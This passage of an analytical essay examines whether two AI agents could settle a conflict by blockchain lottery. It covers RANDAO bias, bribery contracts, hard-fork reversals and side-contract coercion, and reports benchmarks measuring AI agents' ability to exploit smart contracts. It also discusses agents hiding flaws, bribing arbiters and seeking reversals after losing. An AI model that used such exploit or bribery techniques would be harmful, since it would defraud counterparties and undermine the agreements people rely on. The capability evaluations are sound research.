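Ethereum's source of randomness, RANDAO, doesn't allow free retries. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, groups them into epochs of 32, and picks one validator to propose a block in each slot. The proposer signs the current epoch number with its secret key. The network then hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running RANDAO value. Only one valid signature exists for each key and epoch, so the proposer can't try several. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, compares the process to players taking turns shuffling a deck of cards.

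RANDAO is mainly used to choose future block proposers, but contracts can read it too. Each proposer contributes a signature that only it can calculate in advance. Once the previous block has appeared, the proposer knows what the RANDAO value will be with and without its contribution, and can publish or withhold its block, whichever gives the better value. In the discussion of *EIP-4399*, the proposal that let contracts read RANDAO, one participant points out that a proposer has this choice even when a contract names in advance the block whose value it will use, and that a proposer with several slots in a row has more combinations to choose from.

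### What the last contribution is worth

Suppose a contract picks a winner from two players at even odds, and one of them controls the last proposer before the draw. That player can choose between two random values for the draw. If the values are independent, the chance that both make the player lose is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so its chance of winning is 75%.

If it controls the last two slots, it can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither. It then has four values to choose from and loses only if all four are bad, which happens 6.25% of the time. Its chance of winning is therefore 93.75%. In general, k final slots give 2^k values, and a player with an honest chance p of winning has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(2^k). The table includes the 60:40 draw between A and B:

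| Final slots controlled | Values to choose from | Either player, even draw | B, in the 60:40 draw | A, in the 60:40 draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| One | 2 | 75% | 64% | 84% |
| Two | 4 | 93.75% | 87% | 97% |
| Three | 8 | 99.6% | 98% | 99.9% |

Controlling just the last slot can make the lottery worse than war for the other side. If A is certain to control it, B's chance of winning is 16%, below the 28% B needs to prefer the lottery to war. If B is certain to control it, A's chance is 36%, below the 42% A needs. Either side can accept some risk of this. B still prefers the lottery if there is less than a 50% chance that A controls the last slot, and A can accept up to a 75% chance that B does.

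A validator that withholds a block loses the reward for it, which protects small lotteries. In a draw with even odds, a validator that holds only the final slot has a reason to withhold its block only when publishing would lose and withholding would win, which happens a quarter of the time. Even then, it will withhold the block only if the prize is worth more than the reward.

If a block earns a validator $200, the validator won't withhold it to win $100. But if the prize is $1 million, withholding the block when that would turn a loss into a win raises the validator's expected winnings by $250,000 and gives up only $50 in block rewards on average. A validator that controls the last two slots gains $437,500 and gives up $100 on average. A source of randomness that is safe for a raffle can therefore be useless for deciding who gets a valuable site.

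Some developers rely on this calculation to justify skipping the usual wait of about four epochs, or 26 minutes, between accepting a bet and reading RANDAO. The wait ensures that nobody knows when betting who will propose the deciding block. A participant in *Expanding EIP 4399 PREVRANDAO with RANDAO(n)* doubts that lotteries worth less than a block's reward need the full wait. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees* explains that the developers of a game called Prologue skipped it for two minor features after considering what it would cost someone to bias the result and deciding that their players would not enjoy waiting half an hour.

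Dedaub adds that developers should consider all the bets that depend on a block, not just their own. A proposer can influence many small lotteries at once, and together they may be worth more than the block reward. A and B could easily wait half an hour, but a prize they are willing to fight a war over is surely worth more than a block reward.

### How often someone could cheat

A validator can't normally count on having the last slot. One with 10% of the total stake has a 10% chance of being the last proposer before the draw, and a 1% chance of having the last two slots. With that stake, A's chance of winning the 60:40 draw would rise only from 60% to about 62.5%. With 33% of the stake, it would rise to about 69%, and B would still do slightly better than it would in a war.

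Most research on RANDAO concerns a different prize, the right to propose more blocks. In *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the best possible strategy for a cheat that decides at the end of each epoch whether to withhold blocks. The cheat weighs the blocks it would lose against the slots that each RANDAO value would give it later, including slots at the end of an epoch that it could use to cheat again. With this strategy, a cheat with 5% of the stake can propose 5.048% of blocks, one with 10% can propose 10.19%, and one with 20% can propose 20.68%.

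These gains are small because the cheat seldom has several final slots and must give up blocks to choose the result. Alpturer and Weinberg assumed that every block was worth the same. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) drops that assumption to account for profits from maximal extractable value (MEV). Some profits missed in one slot are still available in the next, so a proposer with both slots loses less by withholding the first block. Other profits depend on having several blocks in a row.

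When all blocks pay the same, a cheat with 35% of the stake earns nearly 6% more than an honest validator would. If five consecutive blocks bring a large bonus, the cheat earns about 14% to 15% more. Alpturer and colleagues chose the bonus size only as an illustration, and they note that validators on Ethereum rarely profit from consecutive blocks like this. But their result is a reason not to treat the 2024 figures as a limit on the damage. A lottery worth thousands of times a block's reward is a much larger bonus, and the cheat needs only one slot to influence it.

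A cheat may also be able to secure that slot. In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) consider a slot that everyone can see will be lucrative. Starting several epochs beforehand, colluding validators wait until they have a favourable set of slots, such as several at the end of an epoch. They use these to steer RANDAO towards a value that gives them favourable slots again, and repeat this until they get the target slot. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a summary of the research, a group with 33% of validators could get the target slot 99.5% of the time.

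This matters for A and B because their contract would have to name the deciding block in advance. If A's allies secured the last slot 99.5% of the time, A would win about 84% of draws. Validators have staked roughly $80 billion on Ethereum, so buying a third of that stake would cost more than $26 billion. But the attackers wouldn't have to buy it, since existing staking companies could cooperate for an hour or so.

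*Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack, in which a validator removes an honest proposer's contribution by building on an earlier block and so dropping the proposer's block from the chain. Nagy and colleagues also searched Ethereum's history for manipulation and found no statistically significant trace. Alpturer and Weinberg cite earlier work showing that some staking pools had chances to take more than half of the next epoch's slots. Validators have apparently passed up such chances, but perhaps only because the gains were small.

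### Selling the last contribution

A loser without validators of its own may be able to pay someone else's to manipulate the draw. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract called PayToBias, through which a validator can auction its choice of result. A validator with k final slots shows the contract its contributions to the draw, so that anyone can calculate the 2^k possible results. Bidders offer money for the results they prefer, and the validator has an incentive to produce the one that attracts the most money.

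Such an auction could leave both A and B worse off than a war. Suppose a validator with one final slot puts its choice up for sale. In 52% of draws, both possible values name the same winner, so the validator has nothing to sell. In the other 48%, the validator can choose the winner, and each side would pay almost the full value of the prize to be chosen. If both have the money and the losing bidder gets its bid back, the winning bid gives the validator nearly all of the prize's value. A then expects about 0.36 from the lottery and B about 0.16, compared with 0.42 and 0.28 from fighting.

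### Proposed repairs, and what Ethereum has changed

Alpturer and colleagues examined two remedies. One is to make epochs longer, which reduces the number of extra blocks a cheat can gain under all the reward models they tried. Longer epochs would not help A and B much, because someone would still propose the last block before their draw.

The other remedy is to fine validators that miss slots near the end of an epoch, with larger fines for later slots and for multiple misses. In one version, the fine is 1.125 times a basic penalty for missing the final slot and about 2.34 times for missing the final two. Alpturer and colleagues find that suitable fines can make honesty the best strategy under their reward models. But a fine has to exceed what the validator could win. To protect a $1 million lottery that depended on the final slot, the basic penalty would have to be about $890,000, and an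 honest validator whose connection failed during that slot would owe about $1 million.

*Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes that a committee jointly produce each contribution, which would reduce the number of values available to a cheat with k final slots from 2^k to k + 1. This would greatly limit a cheat with many slots, but matter less for one who wants to win a single draw. The chance of winning a 50/50 draw would fall from 93.75% to 87.5% with two final slots and stay at 75% with one.

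*EIP-7998* (La Rocca and Aryaethn, 2025), one of two formal proposals to change what proposers contribute, would have each proposer sign the previous epoch's RANDAO value and the slot number. Proposers could then no longer calculate their contributions to later epochs far in advance. La Rocca and Aryaethn say this would be a step towards choosing proposers secretly, which they expect to eliminate the bias. On its own, however, the change would still let a proposer calculate its contribution shortly before its slot and withhold it.

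*EIP-8321* (Wedderburn, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the threat from quantum computers. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could recover other validators' secret keys and predict their contributions. The attacker could then use any of its slots in the epoch, not just consecutive slots at the end, to choose among possible random values. Under the proposal, each validator would commit in advance to a long chain of hashes and reveal one link per block. Wedderburn and colleagues acknowledge that a proposer could still choose between revealing its link and forfeiting the block.

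Both proposals are drafts, and Ethereum still uses RANDAO. Its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, mainly concerns who builds blocks and how computers process them. In November 2026, developers scheduled it for a test network on 15 December but set no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They were also debating whether the following upgrade, Hegotá, should focus on protecting against quantum computers. That focus might favour the hash-chain proposal, but it would not change the last contributor's choice.

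### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function, or VRF, lets the holder of a secret key turn an input into a random-looking output and prove that the output is correct. Bonya and Sanso suggest a version for validators in *Ethereum Validator Key Management via DDH-Based Exponent Verifiable Random Functions (eVRF)*. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to contracts, sells a VRF service. An operator calculates the output on its own computer, and the contract checks the proof before using the output.

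The operator learns the result first and can't change it, but can refuse to send it. If the contract then lets someone make a new request, an operator working for one of the players has the same choice as a validator with one final slot, and can raise that player's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The participant in the discussion of RANDAO lotteries mentions the usual safeguards: forbidding second requests and freezing the player's other actions until the number arrives. Under those rules, an operator can still block the prize by staying silent, but can't redirect it. It would lose fees and reputation, which may not deter it much if the prize is large enough. Ferreira notes that users have to trust the service and pay for each value.

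Algorand, another blockchain, uses a VRF to select its validators, but this does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Alpturer and Weinberg cite research that derives bounds on how far a validator can manipulate the selection. Ferreira's claim that the VRF eliminates the last contributor's advantage is therefore too strong.

### Threshold beacons and delay functions

A randomness beacon publishes random values for many users. The best known is drand, which a group of universities, companies and other organizations has run since 2019. Each member holds a share of a secret key and uses it to sign the number of the current round. Once enough members have signed, anyone can combine their signatures into one, and the hash of the combined signature is the random value.

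The beacon's value is the same whichever members sign, so a member that refuses can't change it. If too many refuse, the beacon stops until they return. The greater danger is that enough members could secretly combine their shares and calculate every future value. They couldn't alter a draw, but if they told A these values, A could agree to the lottery only when it was going to win. B would have to trust that the number of corrupt members was below the threshold, much as it would with a panel of arbiters.

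A contract that uses drand must specify the round before the players commit. Anyone can then deliver that round's value to the chain, because the contract can verify its signature. The winner has a strong incentive to send it.

Verifiable delay functions prevent the last contributor from learning the result in time to manipulate it. Computing such a function takes a long series of steps, each using the result of the one before, so adding machines doesn't speed it up. Checking the answer is quick. If the contract ran the final RANDAO value through an hour of this calculation, a proposer would have to publish or withhold its block long before it knew which choice would win. The protection fails if the proposer has hardware hundreds of times faster than the designers allowed for.

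Ethereum's developers planned for years to add a delay function but have not deployed one. CoinDesk reported that researchers at ZenGo, a cryptocurrency wallet company, had found a flaw in Diogenes, a protocol meant to generate the secret starting data. The protocol's developers began redrafting it.

The sources compare as follows:

| Source | Who may know the result first | What they can do | What it costs them |
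|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the current block | Anyone with a transaction in that block | Bet only when they will win | A transaction fee |
| Future block hash, with miners | The miner that finds the block | Discard the block | The block's reward |
| Future block hash on Ethereum today | The proposer | Try other versions of the block | Almost nothing |
| RANDAO | The last proposer | Withhold the block | The block's reward |
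| VRF service | The operator | Withhold the value | Fees and reputation |
| Threshold beacon | Enough members acting together | Predict values and tell a player | Reputation, if anyone finds out |
| RANDAO with a delay function | Someone with far faster hardware | Withhold the block | The hardware and the block's reward |

### Lotteries that failed

Most of the known losses came from simple mistakes by developers. In 2017, the Ethereum lottery SmartBillions offered hackers about $450,000 to break its contract. The contract took the winning number from the hash of an earlier block. Ethereum lets contracts look up only the last 256 block hashes and returns zero for anything older. Security Boulevard's *Predicting Random Numbers in Ethereum Smart Contracts* explains that the contract didn't properly check the block's age, so a player who waited long enough knew the winning number in advance.

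*SmartBillions Lottery* (Posit, 2018), a report in a vulnerability database, adds that the attacker's first guess was one digit off but still matched five digits and paid 20,000 times the stake of 0.01 ether. After winning 200 ether twice in this way, the attacker bet on the exact number, but the owners emptied the contract five minutes before it could pay. The total loss was 400 ether, then worth over $120,000. Posit describes a single attacker, while CoinGeek quotes SmartBillions as congratulating two people. CoinGeek also reports criticism that the company had backed out of its own challenge. An honest winner would have had just as little protection if the owners had decided not to pay.

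HashHeroes Tiles, a 2018 game on Ethereum, chose its winner from a block hash once players had bought all the tiles. MITRE's *CVE-2018-17987* (2018), an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws, states that the last buyer could control who won the prize. This is another case of the last contributor's advantage, and the buyer did not need to be a miner to use it.

Fomo3D, another Ethereum game, paid its main prize to the last person to buy a key before a clock ran out, and each purchase added time to the clock. In August 2018, one player bought a key and then filled the next several blocks with their own expensive transactions, which kept rival purchases out until the clock ran out. The player won about 10,500 ether, worth roughly $3 million. The main prize didn't depend on a random draw, but an attacker could use the same method to make someone miss the deadline for opening a commitment.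 Fomo3D also had a small side lottery based on block data, and some players used programs to work out in advance whether they would win.

EOSDice, a gambling contract on the EOS blockchain, lost about 2,500 EOS (roughly $14,000) on 3 November 2018 because an attacker could calculate its random numbers from public data. The operators changed the formula, but an attacker could still influence some of its inputs and took about 4,600 EOS ($25,000) a week later. Other EOS gambling contracts lost more that autumn because of faults in how they recognized payments.

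### When the loser disputes the draw

The victims in the gambling cases lost money, but a suspect draw between A and B could start the war that the lottery was meant to prevent, even if nobody cheated. Suppose they use RANDAO, the last proposer before the draw misses its slot, and A wins. B can't tell whether the proposer withheld its block to help A or just lost its connection.

B's suspicion would be reasonable. A proposer working for A would withhold its block whenever doing so would change the winner from B to A, which happens 24% of the time. If B initially thought there was a 10% chance that A controlled the last proposer, and honest proposers miss 1% of their slots, B should put the chance of cheating at about 82% after seeing a missed slot and a win for A. Even if B had rewritten itself to incur a penalty as large as the whole prize for rejecting a fair draw, that penalty would no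 longer stop it from fighting.

If the last proposer had published its block, B would have no such complaint, because a corrupt proposer that publishes produces the same value as an honest one. B could still suspect that someone had manipulated RANDAO earlier or dropped another validator's block.

A proposer that missed its slot by accident can try to clear itself by publishing the missing signature. Only one signature is valid, so anyone can then calculate what the result would have been. A would still have won in 60% of such cases, which settles the dispute. In the other 40%, B would have won, so the proposer looks guilty even though it missed the slot by accident.

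Redrawing whenever the last proposer misses its slot fails for the same reason as redrawing after a player refuses to open its commitment. A corrupt proposer could still give A an 84% chance of winning.

A loser that doesn't really suspect manipulation may still use a missed slot as an excuse to defect. Suppose B would normally lose reputation worth 0.30 by defecting, just enough to outweigh the 0.28 it could get by fighting. If there is a 20% chance that other parties will accept its claim that the draw was rigged, the expected loss falls to 0.24, and B fights. B could even create the excuse by paying the last proposer to miss its slot, which might cost little more than the block's reward. The excuse doesn't protect B's collateral if a smart contract takes it automatically, but an arbiter or oracle that decides whether B has defected might accept the excuse.

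A and B can avoid most of these disputes by supplying the random numbers themselves, as in the two-party contract, but they could still disagree about a missed deadline. If B loses because its number didn't reach the chain in time, it can claim that someone blocked its message, as the winner of Fomo3D blocked rival buyers. The main feature planned for Hegotá would make it harder for block builders to exclude valid transactions, though in November 2026 one researcher was urging Ethereum's developers to drop it in favour of work on quantum computers.

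## How contract code is overridden, exploited or undercut

A smart contract can hold a fair draw without securing the prize for the winner. The people who run the blockchain can change its records, someone can exploit a flaw in the code, or a player can use another contract to change what everyone gains by following the rules.

### When a chain's users reverse a result

A blockchain's rules are those of the software its users choose to run. They can install a version that moves money out of an account even if a contract's code forbids it. A change that the old software would reject is called a hard fork. If some users keep the old version, the blockchain splits into two chains, each with its own records.

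Ethereum's users made such a change in 2016, after an attacker drained 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ethereum Blockchain Forks to Return Stolen Funds*. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. Developers instead used an online poll called carbonvote, in which each ether counted as one vote, to choose the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for connecting to the chain. According to a history of the episode on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, there were 3.96 million votes for the fork and 0.57 million against. About 82 million ether existed at the time, so the votes represented less than 6% of the supply.

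The fork took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it had moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which the fund's investors could withdraw their money. This was more than the attacker had taken, because it included ether that friendly hackers had removed from the fund for safekeeping. About 85% of miners adopted the fork. The rest continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's ether was untouched.

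Although the foundation disclaimed responsibility for the decision, developers had a lot of influence over it. They wrote the software, and Fortune (2016) reports that they lobbied for the fork. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin announced that the foundation would concentrate its resources on the new chain.

Validators on the Sui blockchain acted faster in 2025, before holding any vote. On 22 May, attackers drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attackers moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before validators blocked their accounts, which trapped the other $162 million.

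A vote on returning the money opened on 27 May. Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* explains that each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, and that the foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral. The proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more stake voting yes than no, so just over a quarter of the stake could have passed it. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* puts the opposition at under 1%.

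The resulting upgrade let another account make one transaction from each of the attackers' two accounts without the attackers' signatures. The money went to a wallet with six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing company OtterSec held two keys each, and moving the money took four, so any two of the three organizations could move it together.

### When a losing agent could get a reversal

In both cases, users were returning stolen money to a large group of victims. An agent that has lost a draw it agreed to would have a weaker claim, unless it could persuade people that the draw was rigged.

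But users may also intervene when nobody has stolen anything. Fortune's *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via emergency powers* (2022) describes a vote at Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain. One borrower had supplied over 95% of a pool's deposits and borrowed $108 million against them. Solend feared chaos if falling prices triggered an automatic sale, so it asked its token holders for emergency powers over the account. The users of a chain might also reverse a lottery if they feared what the winner would do with the prize, as they easily could if the prize were something two AI agents would fight a war over.

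A reversal is attractive to the loser, B, because unlike war it destroys nothing. If B has a 28% chance of getting the result reversed, trying is worth as much to B as going to war, and B can still fight if the attempt fails. Collateral is a poor deterrent because the contract can't detect lobbying for a reversal, and a fork that returned the prize to B could also return B's collateral.

An agent with influential friends therefore has an advantage before the draw. If A could reverse a loss with probability g and B couldn't, the lottery would be worth 0.40(1 − g) to B. B should refuse it if g is above 30%, the same limit as for a rigged draw.

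A and B can reduce the danger by choosing a chain on which neither they nor their allies hold much stake. The winner can also move the prize quickly, as the attackers did with the $61 million they moved off Sui. If the prize can exist only on one chain, the agreement should specify which version of the chain counts if it splits. Otherwise A may own the prize on one version and B on the other, and the people or machines that obey the owner will have to choose which of them to obey.

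### AI agents that exploit contracts

A flaw in a contract's code can let someone take the prize without changing the chain's rules. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how well AI agents could exploit such flaws. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received a contract's code and a simulated copy of the blockchain, and had an hour to find a flaw and profit from it. Ten models, each with eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

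The models could have read about many of these thefts in their training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after Claude Opus 4.5's training data ended. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of them and took $3.7 million.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it would barely have paid for itself. But in the benchmark, the money an agent could take depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complicated the code was. A contract that held a valuable site would therefore offer a far larger reward, while GPT-5's search cost an average of only $1.22 per contract.

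OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports an even higher success rate on a different test, which used 117 flaws from 40 professional audits and competitions. On the selected subset used to test exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The agents worked on a clean test chain, which is simpler than a copy of a real one. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled severe that nobody could exploit in practice.

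*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports a very different result for 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. Five combinations of model and software tools each tried to exploit every contract without hints. All 110 attempts failed, even though the best agent identified 65% of the flaws in a separate test on the same thefts.

The most detailed test is *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 541 real thefts. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, made on average 43.7% as much as the original attacker, not counting any profit above the attacker's. It took $57.4 million in simulated money from 200 contracts, at a cost of $2.39 each. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function contained the flaw and its type. When agents had to identify these themselves, the best was right 37.5% of the time.

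Such hints may explain part of the gap between these results and the 110 failures, but Opus 4.5 succeeded without any. Funding may also have mattered. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a million units of the chain's currency at the start, while the agents in Peng's test had to obtain the tokens they needed. The tests also used different contracts, which may matter because some are harder to attack. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) found that language models could exploit many flaws within a single contract but struggled when an attack involved several contracts.

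Two very capable agents should not take comfort from any of these rates. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a step change over earlier models in developing exploits for software in general.

### What a hidden flaw is worth

A and B can both inspect the contract before they deposit anything, so a flaw that both find does no harm. But suppose only B discovers a way to empty the contract, and says nothing. If A joins, B can take the prize and A's collateral of 0.42, whoever wins the draw. A should join only if it thinks the chance of this is below about 18%, the same limit as for a custodian that might steal everything. An outsider that finds a flaw could rob both sides.

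An audit that finds no flaws provides limited reassurance. If A thinks there is a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, and its audit would find the flaw 37.5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6.5%. A lottery contract between two players is much shorter than most contracts in these benchmarks, so the starting chance may be lower and the audit better, but B may still have a stronger model than A.

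Repairing a flaw after the deposits are in place is harder still. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in *CyberChainBench* were designed to let someone replace the code. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on 94 of those, and GPT-5.5 stopped the attack without breaking normal use 23.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly every attack, but almost all its repairs also shut out legitimate users.

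If a contract's code can be replaced, whoever controls the updates can rewrite it after losing. Requiring both parties to sign each update prevents this, but the loser can then block a repair that protects the winner's prize.

### Formal verification

Formal verification offers stronger protection than an audit. Engineers specify what the contract must do, then prove that the code does it for every possible input. For A and B, the specification could require the contract to pay out exactly what it received, pay only the side that the draw selects, and let the winner withdraw after the deadline whatever the loser does. The contract is short enough to make such a proof practical.

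A proof shows only that the contract meets its specification. Suppose the engineers prove that the contract always pays the side selected by the two revealed numbers, but forget to require that nobody can copy an opponent's commitment. The proof would be correct, but A could still win every time by copying B's hash and number, as Miller and Bentov warned.

A proof about a contract's source code also assumes that the compiler correctly translates the code into instructions for the blockchain. Park, Zhang and Rosu avoided this assumption in 2020 by verifying the compiled instructions of the contract that takes validators' deposits on Ethereum, and they found compiler bugs in the process. Even a proof about the compiled instructions doesn't cover a stolen key, a false report from an oracle or a hard fork. It also doesn't show that the players have good reasons to follow the rules once they can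 use other contracts.

### Committing first through a second contract

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future choices. The player can then credibly threaten an action it would otherwise not take.

Suppose A controls a system through a unique digital token, and B is willing to fight for it. B can sign up for a lottery with 60:40 odds or one with 90:10 odds in A's favour. A then decides whether to join, fight or destroy the token.

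| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both join the 60:40 lottery | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both join the 90:10 lottery | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| They go to war | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| A destroys the token | 0 | 0 |

Without another contract, B chooses the 60:40 lottery. A might threaten to destroy the token, but B has no reason to believe it, because A would be giving up 0.60. But if A first locks the token in a second contract that will destroy it unless B joins the 90:10 lottery, war becomes worthless to B. B can then get only 0.10 or nothing, so it accepts the worse odds. The draw is still fair, and the lottery's code is unchanged.

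B could have protected itself by moving first. If it had locked up 0.20 in a contract that forfeited the money if B joined any lottery that gave it less than a 40% chance of winning, the 90:10 lottery would have been worth −0.10 to B. A's threat would have failed, so A would have had no reason to make it. But if each side locks itself in before seeing what the other has done, the token is destroyed.

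Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first never hurts a player, because it can always choose a contract that commits it to nothing. The first contract can also respond to the second. For example, A's contract could destroy the token if B deployed any contract that restricted what B could sign, so B's defence would work only if it was already in place.

Checking whether a game is safe from such manoeuvres can be very hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two-contract games in which everyone sees every move. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so no method is likely to be practical for every large game.

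One defence is to design the lottery so that other contracts can't change how the players should behave. Landis and Schwartzbach call this side contract resilience in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), and find that only one of two online sales contracts meant to do the same job has it. Agreeing on the odds and locking up the prize at the same time helps, because A then can't put the token in a second contract. B should also search the chain for contracts that A has already deployed. But A may have committed itself on another chain or in its own private code, where B is less likely to find the commitment.

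### Contracts that pay bribes

Someone can also use a smart contract to bribe the people who decide or record the result. An ordinary bribe requires some trust, because either side may break the deal. A bribery contract removes that need by holding the money and paying automatically once it has evidence that the bribed person did what they promised.

In some cases, the bribe costs nothing if it works. Vitalik Buterin described such an attack in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose eleven arbiters vote on whether B has surrendered a site, and each earns a fee of 0.01 for voting with the majority. B hasn't surrendered it, but promises 0.011 to every arbiter who votes for B if A wins the vote anyway. An arbiter then faces these payments:

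| The arbiter's vote | Most others vote for A | Most others vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| For A | 0.010 | 0 |
| For B | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Each arbiter earns more by voting for B, whatever the others do. If all the arbiters vote for B for this reason, B wins and owes them nothing. If B narrowly loses, B pays five arbiters a total of 0.055.

Arbiters could put up collateral that they lose by voting with the minority, which would force B to promise them larger bribes. With collateral of 0.19 each, B would need up to 1 in its bribery contract, as much as the prize is worth. That would stop a briber without enough money, but one that had enough and expected to win the vote would still expect to get it back.

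Secret voting is a better defence, because the contract can't pay for a vote that it can't check. But it fails if an arbiter can prove how it voted. An AI arbiter running on attested hardware might easily do this, since the hardware that shows the parties that the arbiter is running the approved software could also certify its vote to a briber. The parties would have to prevent the arbiter from proving its vote.

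*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) suggests a more general standard, that honesty should pay better than cheating by some chosen margin, because people may have motives that the analysis leaves out, such as a bribe. With three-of-five keys, for example, B needs to corrupt two arbiters to take 1.42 more than it is owed. To deter this, each arbiter would have to stand to lose more than 0.71 by cheating. Three arbiters would then have to put up more than 2.13 between them, over twice the value of the prize.

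Besides selling influence over the draw, validators could take bribes to leave out B's message until B misses its deadline and loses by default. A would pay up to the full value of the prize for this. But if the deadline is an hour away, about 300 Ethereum blocks could include the message, and A has to keep it out of all of them. B can make this too expensive by offering a fee of more than 1/300 of the prize to whichever validator includes the message. For a $1 million prize, that is about $3,300.

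This defence depends on validators competing for B's fee. If a large group agrees to reject any block that contains B's message, a validator that accepts the fee may lose its whole block. B could also use such a group after losing an honest draw, by paying its members to vote for a fork. Under the rules of the Sui vote, B would have needed only a little over a quarter of the stake to vote yes, provided that just enough of the rest voted no to reach the required turnout and the others abstained.

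## Building a joint successor to carry out the result

After a lottery run by a smart contract, A and B both still exist, and the loser can keep looking for a way round the result. The two agents could instead build a new AI system together, hand it everything they control and shut themselves down. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, reached this idea by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to watch over people whose interests differ from its own. Two AI agents could avoid that problem too by creating a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it.

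Dai argues that the agents would need to check the new AI only while they built it, which seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one. Minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. But Dai notes that this process may stop once only two groups remain, because nobody is left to be the third party. If A and B are the only great powers, they have no third party from the start.

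The idea later became known as a value handshake. LessWrong's *value handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them, they can rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60:40 mix. The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits better, and it faces any third party as a single agent.

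### The steps

A lottery settlement carried out by a joint successor takes six steps:

1. The agents agree on a specification, which includes the odds.
2. They train the successor or write its code.
3. Each side inspects it.
4. Each side transfers its forces, its other assets and its claim to the site.
5. They shut down the old agents, or restrict them so that they can't act against the successor.
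6. The successor holds the draw and uses the site as the winner would have used it.

As with rewriting, the draw comes last because an agent that had already lost would have no reason to complete the earlier steps. Once B has transferred everything and shut down, its chance of winning a fight is close to zero, so the compliance condition holds without any collateral.

### Why a weighted goal does not produce a lottery

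The 60:40 mix in Alexander's example seems to match a 60:40 lottery, but a successor that maximizes 0.6 of A's utility plus 0.4 of B's would never hold a draw over an indivisible site:

| Successor's choice | Worth to A | Worth to B | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the site to A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Give the site to B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Hold a 60:40 draw | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The successor always gives the site to A. B can work this out in advance and won't take part, because war is worth 0.28 to B and this successor is worth nothing to it.

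The weights also mean little unless the agents first agree on a common scale for their utilities. Doubling every number in B's utility function would not change B's behavior, but it would raise the successor's score for giving B the site from 0.40 to 0.80, and B would then get the site every time.

Even a divisible prize may go entirely to one side. If every resource can make equal numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, and each AI wants as many of its own product as possible, a successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 will make only paperclips. It would make thumbtacks only from resources that could yield more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. The agents would have to specify the proportions directly to get Alexander's mix.

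Compromise is easier when an outcome between the two extremes is valuable to both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical race between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to eliminate the animal suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. Both would prefer any future they each value at more than 50, and a successor could aim for such a future directly. A and B have no such middle outcome because only one of them can have the site.

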